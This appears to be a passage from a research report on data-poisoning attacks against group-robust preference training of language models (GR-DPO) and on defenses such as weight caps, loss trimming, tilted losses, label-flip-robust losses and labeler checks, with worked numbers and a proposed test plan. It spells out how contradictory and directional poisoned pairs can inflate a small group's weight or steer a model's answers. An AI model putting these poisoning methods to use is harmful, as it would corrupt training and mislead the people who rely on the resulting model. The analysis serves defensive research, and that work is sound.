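α_g ≤ c · N_g / N

With c = 5, a group with 2% of the data can't exceed a weight of 0.10. In the five-group example, the cap applies from the first step because GR-DPO starts every group at 0.20. The other groups keep at least 90% of the total weight, which gives their pairs a leverage of about 0.92. Without the cap, that leverage falls to 0.07. A sabotage attack with contradictory pairs would therefore slow the other groups' training by about 8% instead of almost stopping it.

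GR-DPO's weights are running products, so the trainer should cap the stored weights as well as the ones it applies. If it caps only the applied weights and lets the stored ones grow, a group could stay at its cap long after its loss has fallen.

A cap is less effective against steering. The table extends the toy model, in which the attacker's group holds 2% of the data and everyone else prefers A. It shows where the margin settles. A negative margin means that the attacker's answer, B, wins.

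| Contradictory share of the attacker's group | Worst-group loss | Worst-group regret | Worst-group loss with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.14 | −2.82 | −1.14 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −2.65 | −1.49 |
| 40% | −2.93 | −2.44 | −1.20 |
| 60% | −8.3 | −2.13 | −0.80 |
| 80% | −15.3 | −1.62 | −0.11 |

The regret rule and the cap both remove the large gains from adding contradictory pairs. Under the regret rule, the attacker does best with no contradictory pairs. Under the cap, a few still help, because an all-directional group needs a weight of only about 0.06 to reach −1.14, so its weight can still rise. A does not win under either rule, whereas plain DPO ends close to a tie even when all of the attacker's pairs are directional.

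Using both rules together isn't clearly better. The cap would stop the all-directional attack at about −1.71 under regret, compared with −1.14 under loss. Contradictory pairs would no longer help the attacker, but the attacker would still do slightly better than with the best mixture under the cap alone.

The cap's main advantage is that it limits the poison's influence however clever the attacker is. Poisoned pairs' share of the training objective can be at most c times their share of the data. With c = 5, an attack that needs 3% poison under plain DPO would need at least 0.6%, if upweighting examples works as well as adding more. However, injecting pairs into a group also raises that group's cap. Adding 200 pairs to the small group's 200 nearly doubles its maximum weight, from 0.10 to about 0.20. A trainer could prevent this by basing the caps on group sizes fixed before data collection.

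This protection also reduces how much a real minority benefits from reweighting. Suppose a sincere 2% group disagrees with everyone else on one comparison and the prompt doesn't identify the group. The group's loss is 3.91 under plain DPO, 0.693 under worst-group training, and 2.30 with a cap of c = 5. The capped version therefore provides about half of the improvement that worst-group training does.

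### Mixing in fixed weights or penalizing uneven ones

GR-DPO has an optional trade-off parameter χ that mixes the adaptive weights with fixed ones. This caps each group's combined weight at (1 − χ)·μ_g + χ, where μ_g is the group's fixed weight. Ramesh and colleagues note that the mixing limits the influence of the player who sets the weights.

The parameter limits a group's weight but not its leverage, so it is a poor defense for very small groups. If the fixed weights equal the data shares and χ is 0.1, a group with 2% of the data can reach a weight of 0.118 and a leverage of 5.9. A group with 0.2% can reach a weight of 0.102 and a leverage of 51. Equal fixed weights, which Ramesh and colleagues mention as an option, are even worse. With five groups, the upper limit on a group's weight is at least 0.20 for any χ, so a pair in the 2% group could always reach a leverage of 10 or more.

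*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* studies a softer limit, a penalty on weights that differ from one another. The weights maximize

Σ_g λ_g · L_g − ν · d(λ, uniform)

where λ_g is group g's weight, d measures the distance from equal weights, and ν sets the strength of the penalty. If d is the KL divergence, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g/ν). They depend on the current losses, so a constant gap no longer compounds. With ν = 1, a gap of 0.4 gives the small group in the five-group example a weight of 0.27. Even the largest gap that evenly split labels can create at a zero margin, 0.693, raises the weight only to 0.33.

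The weakness is again the starting point, because equal weights already give the 2% group a leverage of 10, and no penalty for departing from equal weights can reduce it. A penalty for departing from the data shares would be much stricter. With ν = 1, the same gap of 0.693 would raise the group's weight from 0.02 to about 0.04.

The paper also proves the most relevant guarantee so far for group DRO with bad labels. An attacker may corrupt labels arbitrarily, and the algorithm still finds parameters ŵ that satisfy

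‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C · OPT_m + ε

where w* is the best set of parameters for the penalized worst-group objective, OPT_m is the loss of w* on its worst group, C is a constant, and ε is a small error that shrinks with more data. The result holds even without the penalty. It covers only a single artificial neuron with squared loss, and it requires each group's inputs to be well spread out.

The guarantee is weakest when an attacker poisons a whole group, which is the case that matters here. If the attacker fills one group with random 0 and 1 labels, every model has a squared loss of at least 0.25 on that group, so OPT_m is at least 0.25. The theorem then allows a squared distance of C/4 from the best parameters, even if every other group is clean. The theorem also measures success against w*, which the poisoned group has already influenced. The bound is more useful when only a few labels in each group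 are bad, because OPT_m can then stay small.

### Dropping the highest losses

DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues developed after their experiments on the reoffending data, discards examples that look too difficult. In each batch of n examples, it:

1. computes every example's loss and sorts the losses;
2. drops the εn examples with the highest losses, rounded down;
3. applies a robust objective such as CVaR to the rest and updates the model.

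Here ε is the trainer's guess at the share of bad data, which must be below one half. The method discards examples only for that step, so a dropped example can return in a later batch if its loss falls.

| Dataset | Plain training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Celebrity photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

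These are worst-group accuracies. The gain is largest on the photographs, though the 95% confidence intervals for the two robust methods almost touch. Training also became steadier, but worst-group accuracy still varied about twice as much between passes as under plain training. The best ε on the photographs was 0.005, and accuracy fell when ε was too large. The researchers chose models and settings using a validation set with group labels, and they report that choosing without them is very hard.

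Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) criticize DORO's theory in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*. Zhai and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to their objective performs well, but there is no proof that the algorithm gets close to that solution, and no bound on how long it would take. The critics add that the proofs rest on unconventional assumptions and don't reduce to standard results on outliers when the training and test data match. They also object to DORO's use of objectives like CVaR, which may amplify the outliers that remain.

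Their alternative guarantees that if an attacker replaces a share ε of the training data, the error in the robust objective grows only as √ε. It does this by repeatedly computing averages that a few extreme points can't distort. The algorithm applies to logistic regression, which is what DPO becomes with fixed features and a uniform reference policy. But it protects against small shifts in each example's features and doesn't account for groups, so it wouldn't serve GR-DPO's purpose.

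DORO doesn't use group tags either, and Zhai and colleagues leave a version for group DRO to future work. Their own theory suggests that small groups would be a problem. One of their bounds on worst-group loss contains the term

3σ/α · √(ε/(1 − ε))

where α is the smallest group's share of the data and σ bounds the typical size of the loss. With a 2% group and 1% bad data, this is about 15σ, too large to be informative. There is a practical obstacle as well. GR-DPO draws one pair at a time, which leaves nothing to sort, and with ε = 0.005 a batch needs at least 200 pairs before DORO drops even one.

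Dropping the pairs with the highest loss would often remove sincere dissent and keep contradictory pairs, which can increase the attacker's weight. If honest people agree 93% of the time, a well-fitted model has a loss of 2.66 on each dissenting label. Dropping the worst 2% of pairs then lowers the honest groups' average loss from 0.25 to 0.20, which widens the loss gap that gives the attacker's group its weight.

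Trimming also makes the model more extreme. In the example of 100 labels, removing the ten minority labels leaves 90 that all agree, so the margin no longer stops at 2.2 and the model keeps moving toward the majority's answer.

Trimming works better against directional pairs that oppose what the model has learned from other data. At a margin of 3 in favor of A, a label for B has a loss of 3.05, which is higher than the loss of the honest dissent above, so dropping the 2% of pairs with the highest loss could remove all of a 2% attack. An attacker can avoid this by targeting a question that nobody else has answered, because those pairs start at a loss of 0.693 like all the others, and their loss falls as the model learns them.

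### Tilting within and across groups

Trimming and worst-group training pull in opposite directions, one away from high losses and the other toward them. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, combine the two in a method called TERM. It replaces the average of the losses f_i with

R(t) = (1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σ_i exp(t · f_i) )

Each example's weight is proportional to exp(t · f_i), where t is the tilt. A positive tilt gives high losses more weight, and a negative tilt gives them less. As t approaches zero, R becomes the ordinary average. R approaches the highest loss as t goes to infinity and the lowest loss as t goes to negative infinity.

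With groups, the trainer can use two tilts. The first, τ, combines the losses inside each group into a group loss R_g(τ), and the second, t, combines the groups:

J(t, τ) = (1/t) · log( Σ_g (N_g/N) · exp(t · R_g(τ)) )

A negative τ reduces the weight of the worst-fitted pairs within each group, and a positive t then gives more weight to groups whose remaining loss is high. Unlike in GR-DPO, each group's starting weight is its share of the data, and the weights depend on current losses.

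How much this helps against contradictory pairs depends on τ. For one evenly split comparison, the two losses are −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m). With τ = −1, the group loss is

−log( (σ(m) + σ(−m)) / 2 ) = log 2 ≈ 0.693

at every margin, because the two probabilities always sum to 1. The labels then have no effect on the model's answer, but the group keeps its high loss and the weight that comes with it. With τ = −2, the group loss is

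−½ · log( (σ(m)² + σ(−m)²) / 2 )

which is 0.693 at a zero margin but falls toward 0.347 as the margin moves far in either direction. The model can lower the group's loss by siding with one label and ignoring the other, which takes away part of the attacker's weight.

With a tilt of −1 or −2, the loss is lowest at an extreme preference for B even if only 51% of the labels favor B. An attacker could therefore turn a nearly even split into directional poison by adding a few labels. The tilt also distorts honest disagreement. Plain DPO matches a 55 to 45 split with a margin of 0.2, whereas the tilted loss is lowest when the model treats the split as unanimous.

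Li, Beirami and colleagues showed in experiments that two tilts can handle noise and imbalance together, at least when the noise is random. They used a dataset on HIV-1, made one class 20 times rarer than the other, and shuffled the labels on 30% of the examples. The table gives accuracy on the rare class.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% of labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 50.3% | 24.0% |
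| A distributionally robust method | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Focal loss, which favors difficult examples | 80.6% | 56.5% |
| TERM, τ = −2 within classes and t = 50 across them | 83.6% | 77.8% |

The fall from 62.2% to 5.1% is another sign that robust weighting can fail badly when labels are wrong. TERM lost only about six points.

In another test, the researchers simulated 100 annotators labeling small photographs, with 20 annotators always right and 80 answering at random. They treated each annotator as a group and used a tilt of −2 across the groups. Accuracy was 82.5%, as good as if they had removed the 80 bad annotators by hand. The same setting would defeat a group of contradictory pairs because it ignores the groups the model fits worst, which is the opposite of what GR-DPO does.

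Li, Beirami and colleagues say they tested random noise, not adversarial noise, and that TERM may fit the bad labels when they are numerous and follow a pattern. Their longer version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2023), adds proofs that the training algorithms converge and reports that training takes two to three times as long as plain training. Neither result shows how well TERM resists an attacker who chooses the labels.

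### When the attacker controls all or part of a group

Whether a rule works depends partly on whether the group still has honest pairs. The next table uses the five-group example to compare a small group that has only 200 contradictory pairs with one that also has 200 honest pairs on other prompts. The honest pairs in every group have a loss of 0.293. For TERM, τ is −2 and t is 10. This value of t amplifies a gap in loss as much as 1,000 steps of GR-DPO with η = 0.01.

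| Rule | Weight of a wholly contradictory group | Weight of a half-honest group |
|---|---|---|
| GR-DPO after 1,000 steps | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Regret after 1,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cap with c = 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| TERM, model still indifferent | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| TERM, model has sided with one label | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The attacker's weight under trimming depends on how losses are distributed among the honest pairs. If every honest pair had a loss of 0.293, the contradictory pairs would have the highest loss in the dataset, and trimming would remove them first. If 0.293 is an average that includes pairs from sincere dissenters, trimming removes those pairs instead, and the attacker's weight is at least as high as under GR-DPO.

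Weighting by regret gives the lowest weights, but it creates a new way to harm the real members of the half-honest group. Without the attack, their 200 pairs would have a weight of 0.20. The contradictory pairs have no regret, so they halve the group's average regret and make the group look better served than it is. After 1,000 steps, the group's weight is 0.05, and the honest pairs' half is only 0.025. The loss on those pairs would then rise and restore some of the weight, but worst-group regret training doesn't prioritize them until their regret is twice that of everyone else. A cap avoids this problem because the honest pairs would keep a weight of 0.10.

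With directional pairs, honest members can protect a group if they label the same comparisons as the attacker. Suppose 70% of a group's labels on a comparison are honest and 30% are poisoned. Ordinary averaging gives a margin of 0.85 in favor of the honest answer, and a negative tilt or trimming inside the group increases that margin. If the attacker supplies 70% of the labels, the same rules favor the poisoned answer.

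If an attacker controls a whole group and labels it consistently, a negative tilt has nothing to discount, and regret gives the labels full weight. Only a limit on leverage still restricts them. No rule based on loss could do better without also failing honest groups, because an attacker can submit exactly the labels that a sincere minority would. The two groups would then have the same losses, floors and gradients at every step, so the rule would have to give them the same weight.

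## Defenses that check the data and the group's members

A trainer can't tell an attacker from a sincere minority by their losses, so it has to use other information, such as the text of the pairs, who supplied them, or labels from a trusted source. Filtering out training examples that look unusual, a popular shortcut, can also remove those from genuine minorities.

### Filters remove minorities along with poison

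Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, who showed that reweighting can amplify poison, also tested a filter called EPIc on the same bird and celebrity photographs. During training, EPIc repeatedly drops images whose gradients are far from those of other images. It eventually removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed most images of the smallest genuine group at about the same rate, and far fewer images from the large groups.

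To measure the damage, they compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove minority images. On a tenth of the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% with the minority images protected and 40.5% with ordinary EPIc. Overall accuracy was about 94% either way, so it did not reveal the problem. On the full set of photographs, the gap was much smaller (45.9% against 43.6%) and within the variation between runs. The backdoor almost never worked with either version, so removing the minority images added no protection.

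When groups are declared, a trainer could use the tags to exempt small groups from filtering, but this would also exempt the attacker's pairs, which carry a small group's tag.

The researchers also combined EPIc with JTT, the method that trains a second model on repeated copies of misclassified images. They kept JTT from repeating any image that EPIc had flagged. On the bird photographs, getting the backdoor's success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. A filter that flagged only the poison would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80%. The methods are therefore compatible in principle, but EPIc couldn't separate the poison from the other images.

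Some federated defenses have a similar drawback. When the server took the median of the clients' updates for each parameter instead of their average, overall accuracy barely changed, but worst-group accuracy fell by 24 points.

A filter like EPIc might not even catch contradictory preference pairs. If an attacker submits 100 votes for A and 100 for B on one comparison, the votes' gradients form two tight clusters, so none is isolated.

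### Searching for contradictions directly

The trainer can easily find exact contradictions by searching each group for pairs with the same prompt and responses but opposite labels. Deciding what to do with them is harder, because if the trainer deletes both labels, an attacker can erase any honest pair by submitting a reversed copy.

A safer rule is to combine all votes on a comparison into one majority label before training, as Ramesh and colleagues did with the survey data. Each comparison then has a single label, so the loss floor falls to zero, and an attacker has to outvote the honest members to change that label. However, this removes honest disagreement from the data, and the search would still miss paraphrased prompts.

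Even without any contradiction, a pair's loss stays at 0.693 if its two responses are identical, because the margin is then zero for every model, whatever the label. A trainer should remove such pairs, which can also arise by accident. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reports that in a test on 160,000 pairs from Reddit, 35,256 had no difference between the responses as the model saw them. This probably happened because the experiment cut each text off after 256 tokens, so a long prompt left no room for the response. In GR-DPO, a group with long prompts could gain weight this way without any attacker.

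### Preference losses designed for wrong labels

That paper, from October 2026, proposes a defense called Trim-K. It relies on the earlier result by Yang and colleagues that, in a linear model, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of this change is the same whichever response is labeled as preferred, so a trainer can calculate it for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K then removes the K pairs whose flips would change the gradient the most, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

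For any attack with at most K flips, the gradient differs from that of plain DPO on clean data by no more than

(error from discarding K pairs) + K · δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest change that flipping any one of the remaining pairs could cause. With 10,000 pairs, 100 flips and β = 0.1, the first term is at most 0.004 and the second about 0.002. To turn this into a limit on how far the model's parameters can move, the proof divides by a measure of the loss's curvature, which can be very small. The guarantee also assumes that the model is linear in fixed features, that training stays within a bounded region, and that the attacker only flips labels.

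The main experiment flipped 30% of the Reddit labels in three ways. The table shows the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean labels and the policy each method produced, so lower is better.

| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty for leaving the reference | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
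| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO, which corrects for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Against the targeted attack, trimming alone did worse than no defense because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, so tests with random noise are a poor guide to how a method will perform against an attacker who chooses the labels.

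Smaller attacks are more relevant to small groups, and against such attacks the defense did more harm than good. In tests on three datasets of 6,000 pairs, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels moved plain DPO 0.010 to 0.015 away from the clean policy. Trim-K with the penalty ended at least twice as far away.

### A flip budget inside a small group

The guarantee allows for K flips anywhere in the dataset, but it assumes that every remaining pair counts equally. In the example with 10,000 pairs and a small group of 200, suppose an attacker flips 100 of the small group's labels. That is 1% of the dataset but half of the group. If the groups have similar features, Trim-K with K = 100 removes about two of the group's pairs, which leaves about 99 of the flips.

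Those flips make up 1% of the objective under plain DPO, but under GR-DPO they make up 10% when the group's weight is 0.20 and 46% if it reaches 0.93. The budget therefore doesn't hold for the group, even with fixed weights.

A trainer could instead apply a separate budget to each group. But if the only known limit is 100 flips in total, the trainer must assume all of them could be in any one group and remove 100 pairs from each. The large groups would lose 4% of their data and the small one would lose half. With a limit of 200 flips, the small group would lose all of its data.

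The guarantee does not cover injected pairs. An attacker can write contradictory pairs with very similar responses. Trim-K ranks such pairs near the bottom, but their average loss is still at least 0.693.

Other robust losses could even increase the weight a group gains from contradictory pairs if the trainer also used those losses to update group weights. When a pair appears with both labels, rDPO's corrections cancel, so the average loss is the same as under plain DPO. On consistent labels, rDPO's loss can be negative. If the trainer assumes a 10% flip rate, a consistent pair with a margin of 3 has a loss of −0.33 instead of 0.05. The loss gap between a consistent group and an evenly split one then grows from 0.64 to 1.02.

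*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes a loss called DPO-PRO for data with several votes per comparison. If a share q of the votes favors response A, DPO-PRO allows for the true share to differ from q by up to √(ρ · q · (1 − q)), in whichever direction raises the loss, where ρ is set by the trainer. This discourages the model from being confident where people disagree, but with only one vote per comparison, DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO.

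DPO-PRO would make honest disagreement look more like an attack. With ρ = 0.1, the floor for a group that splits 75 to 25 rises from 0.562 to 0.667, close to the 0.693 of an evenly split group, while a unanimous group's floor stays at zero. The published tests also used only random noise. As judged by a reward model, DPO-PRO's win rate was slightly below plain DPO's at 30% noise (27.0% to 27.8%, depending on ρ, against 28.2%) but above it at 60% noise, when most of the labels were wrong.

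### What independent labelers make possible

A trainer who knows which person supplied each label can do much more. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study data from N separate sources with m examples each. An attacker controls a share α of the sources, less than half, and can replace their data with anything. If the data came as a single pool with a fixed share of corrupted examples, no method could get arbitrarily close to the best possible error, however large the pool. With separate sources this becomes possible. The extra error shrinks roughly as

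1/√(k·m) + α/√m

where k is the number of honest sources.

For each pair of sources, the method looks for the model on which their average losses differ most. It keeps a source only if this difference is small between that source and at least half of the others, then trains on the sources it kept. A dishonest source can pass only by resembling an honest one, which limits the harm it can do.

The researchers also prove that merging the sources before training removes this protection, even if the trainer then uses a robust method. GR-DPO as published records each pair's group but not its labeler, so it merges the data from all labelers in a group.

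If each labeler counts as a source, the number of labels per person matters more than the number of people. Suppose a fifth of a group's labelers are dishonest and the trainer collects 2,000 labels in total. The formula gives 0.088 for 200 people with ten labels each and 0.045 for 20 people with 100 each. These figures omit constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between them is meaningful. A separate lower bound confirms that adding people can't replace adding labels per person.

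This kind of filter could catch contradictory labels. If one person votes both ways on the same comparisons, no model can get that person's average loss below 0.693, while some model fits each consistent labeler well. If the attacker splits the votes between two accounts, one of them will disagree with the honest members who answered the same questions, and removing that account ends the contradiction.

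The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. A trainer should therefore assign prompts at random within a group, instead of letting labelers choose them, and compare labelers only with others in their group. If the filter treated whole groups as sources, it would remove a sincere minority group for differing from most of the others.

*FLEA* (2021) uses a similar filter to identify sources that would stop fairness-aware training from producing a fair classifier. Its guarantee covers only some definitions of fairness. It also compares every pair of sources, which becomes slow when there are many. A group of 40 labelers would need 780 comparisons.

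These checks don't help a group whose labels all come from one contractor, because there is nobody to compare the contractor with. They also fail if the attacker controls half or more of a group's accounts.

### When labelers answer different questions

*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) shows that even one dishonest user can make a shared model unreliable when honest users have different data. Suppose only two people label a certain comparison. One prefers A, the other prefers B, and one of them is lying. If the trainer must give everyone the same model, no method can pick the honest answer more reliably than a coin flip, even with unlimited data.

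Separate models avoid the problem, because each person's model can follow that person's own labels. Qiao gives an algorithm that learns such a model for every honest user while sharing data between them. The total data it needs grows with the number of dishonest users, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of users.

Adding the group's name to the prompt is a partial version of this remedy, but honest members of a poisoned group still get the poisoned answers because their prompts carry the same name. If a group has only one source, separation can at best contain the damage.

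Qiao's example also shows why several members should label each comparison. If 10% of a group's labelers are dishonest and the trainer picks three at random for each comparison, dishonest labelers form a majority on 2.8% of comparisons. With five labelers, that falls to 0.9%. The trainer must then collect three or five times as many labels, or use fewer comparisons.

### Checking labelers

The estimates for the checks below are calculations, not measurements from tests of these defenses.

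Verifying membership prevents outsiders from joining a group just by choosing its tag. It doesn't stop a real member from submitting false labels. If a contractor collects the data, the trainer also has to verify the people who provided it. Verifying traits such as nationality means collecting personal information, which may put off honest members of a small group.

A limit on pairs per labeler makes verification much more useful. Suppose the small group's 200 honest pairs come from 20 people with ten each, and one attacker adds ten contradictory pairs. With the loss gap of 0.4 used earlier, the attacker's pairs raise the group's weight from 0.20 to 0.23 over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.65 if the attacker added 200 pairs. Without verification, the attacker can get around the limit by opening 20 accounts.

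A strict limit also makes dishonest labelers harder to identify, because each one leaves less evidence. The trainer can get around this by collecting many labels from each person, training on only some of them, and using the rest only to check how well that person agrees with the others.

Another cheap check is to ask people the same question twice. This would expose an attacker who contradicts their own answers from one account, but not one who uses two accounts that each answer consistently. The trainer can also use the repeated answers to see whether a group's high loss comes from careless answers or from stable differences between people, though two coordinated accounts would look like stable differences.

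### Trusted labels and alerts

A trainer can also ask trusted members of the group to relabel a random sample. How well this works depends on how much honest members disagree. Suppose half of a group's 400 pairs are contradictory. If honest members choose the majority answer 90% of the time, trusted labels should match 82% of honest labels but only 66% of all labels in the poisoned group. Relabeling about 42 pairs would catch the attack 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

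If honest members choose the majority answer only 75% of the time, the match rates are 62.5% and 56.25%. The trainer would have to relabel about 380 pairs, nearly the whole group. Both estimates assume that the trainer already knows how often honest members agree.

Trusted labels could also set the group weights. The model would train on all pairs, but the trainer would update the group weights using only the loss on trusted pairs, so contradictory pairs would no longer directly raise the measured loss. They would still take up part of the weight the group received. With 50 trusted pairs and 75% agreement, the loss estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. At η = 0.01, an error of that size roughly doubles or halves the group's relative weight over 1,000 steps.

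Directional pairs could still exploit this rule. If they make the model serve the group worse, the group's trusted loss rises and all of its pairs gain weight, including the poisoned ones. The extra weight helps if honest labels outnumber false ones on the affected questions, but otherwise it strengthens the attack.

*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) describes a more basic limit in settings where participants train a model together and check one another's updates. When they judge updates by how the model behaves on their own data, the participants with the most to learn from others are the least able to judge. The comparison with preference training is loose, because a central trainer can read the data and pay for trusted labels. But the trainer knows least about small groups, and a trusted sample good enough to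 check such a group thoroughly could replace much of its data.

They also show how an average can hide an attack. In a test on predicting diabetes, two of ten participants were malicious. Under three published defenses, the final model predicted that no one had diabetes. Its error rate was 32%, the same as the best result in the study they were reproducing. A trainer should therefore break down results on trusted data by topic and by answer.

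Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect that defenses which compare data with a small trusted set will remove minority examples if that set contains too few of them. They suggest that a trusted set with enough examples from every group might solve this, though they didn't test it.

An alert that triggers when a group's weight rises while its loss stays flat would catch the simplest attack. An honest group whose loss can't go any lower would also trigger it, so the trainer should respond by holding the weight steady and relabeling a sample of the group's data, not by deleting the group.

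The alert could miss the attack that steers the model, because the loss of the attacker's group falls as that attack succeeds. In the earlier toy model, a group with 80% contradictory and 20% directional pairs has a loss that falls from 1.16 to 0.56 as the margin moves from +3 to −3. Tracking loss by labeler or topic would show that most of the group's pairs aren't improving.

The alert threshold should come from earlier, trusted runs. In one of Raynal and Troncoso's tests, participants calculated their acceptance threshold from one another's updates, and an attacker almost tripled it by making those updates differ more.

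### How to test the full attack

A direct test could use a small open model and the sizes in the worked example, with 10,000 honest pairs and one group of only 200. The five-country survey data wouldn't be enough on its own, because its smallest group holds 12% of the pairs. Each version of the experiment would add 200 pairs to the small group:

- honest pairs, as a control for the group's larger size;
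- contradictory pairs;
- directional pairs;
- 160 contradictory and 40 directional pairs.

The experimenters would train on each dataset with plain DPO, with fixed equal group weights, and with GR-DPO. They would also record the weights from the GR-DPO run with honest additions and replay them on the poisoned data. Comparing the replay with ordinary GR-DPO would show how much the attacker gains by changing the weights. Comparing the replay with plain DPO would show how much the attacker gains from the weight the small group would have received anyway.

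Further runs should keep the poisoned pairs the same and fix their leverage at 1, 10 and 47. Other runs should use ten times as many different poisoned pairs at a leverage of 1. Comparing the two would show whether repeating a few examples has the same effect as adding new ones.

One target should be a claim that appears in no honest pair, and another a question on which other groups have honest data. For each target, the experimenters should measure how often the model gives the attacker's answer when the prompt names the poisoned group, when it names another group, and when it names none. They should also record each group's weight at every step, the loss on each type of pair, and accuracy on trusted labels. At least ten random seeds would be sensible, because a few extra draws from a small group can change its weight considerably.

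Tests of these defenses also need an honest control, so some datasets should include an unpoisoned group that is the same size as the poisoned one and splits 75 to 25 on most questions. Every filter, leverage cap and alert should run on both groups, and the results should include how much poison each one stopped and how much honest data or weight it removed. The attackers should know the defense and adapt to it, for example by paraphrasing prompts, writing nearly identical responses or dividing contradictory votes between accounts.

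If the small group's weight rises in these runs but the model gives the attacker's answer no more often than under plain DPO, the attack can waste training but not steer the model. If the weight doesn't rise even with exact contradictions and no defense, the attack fails at its first step.
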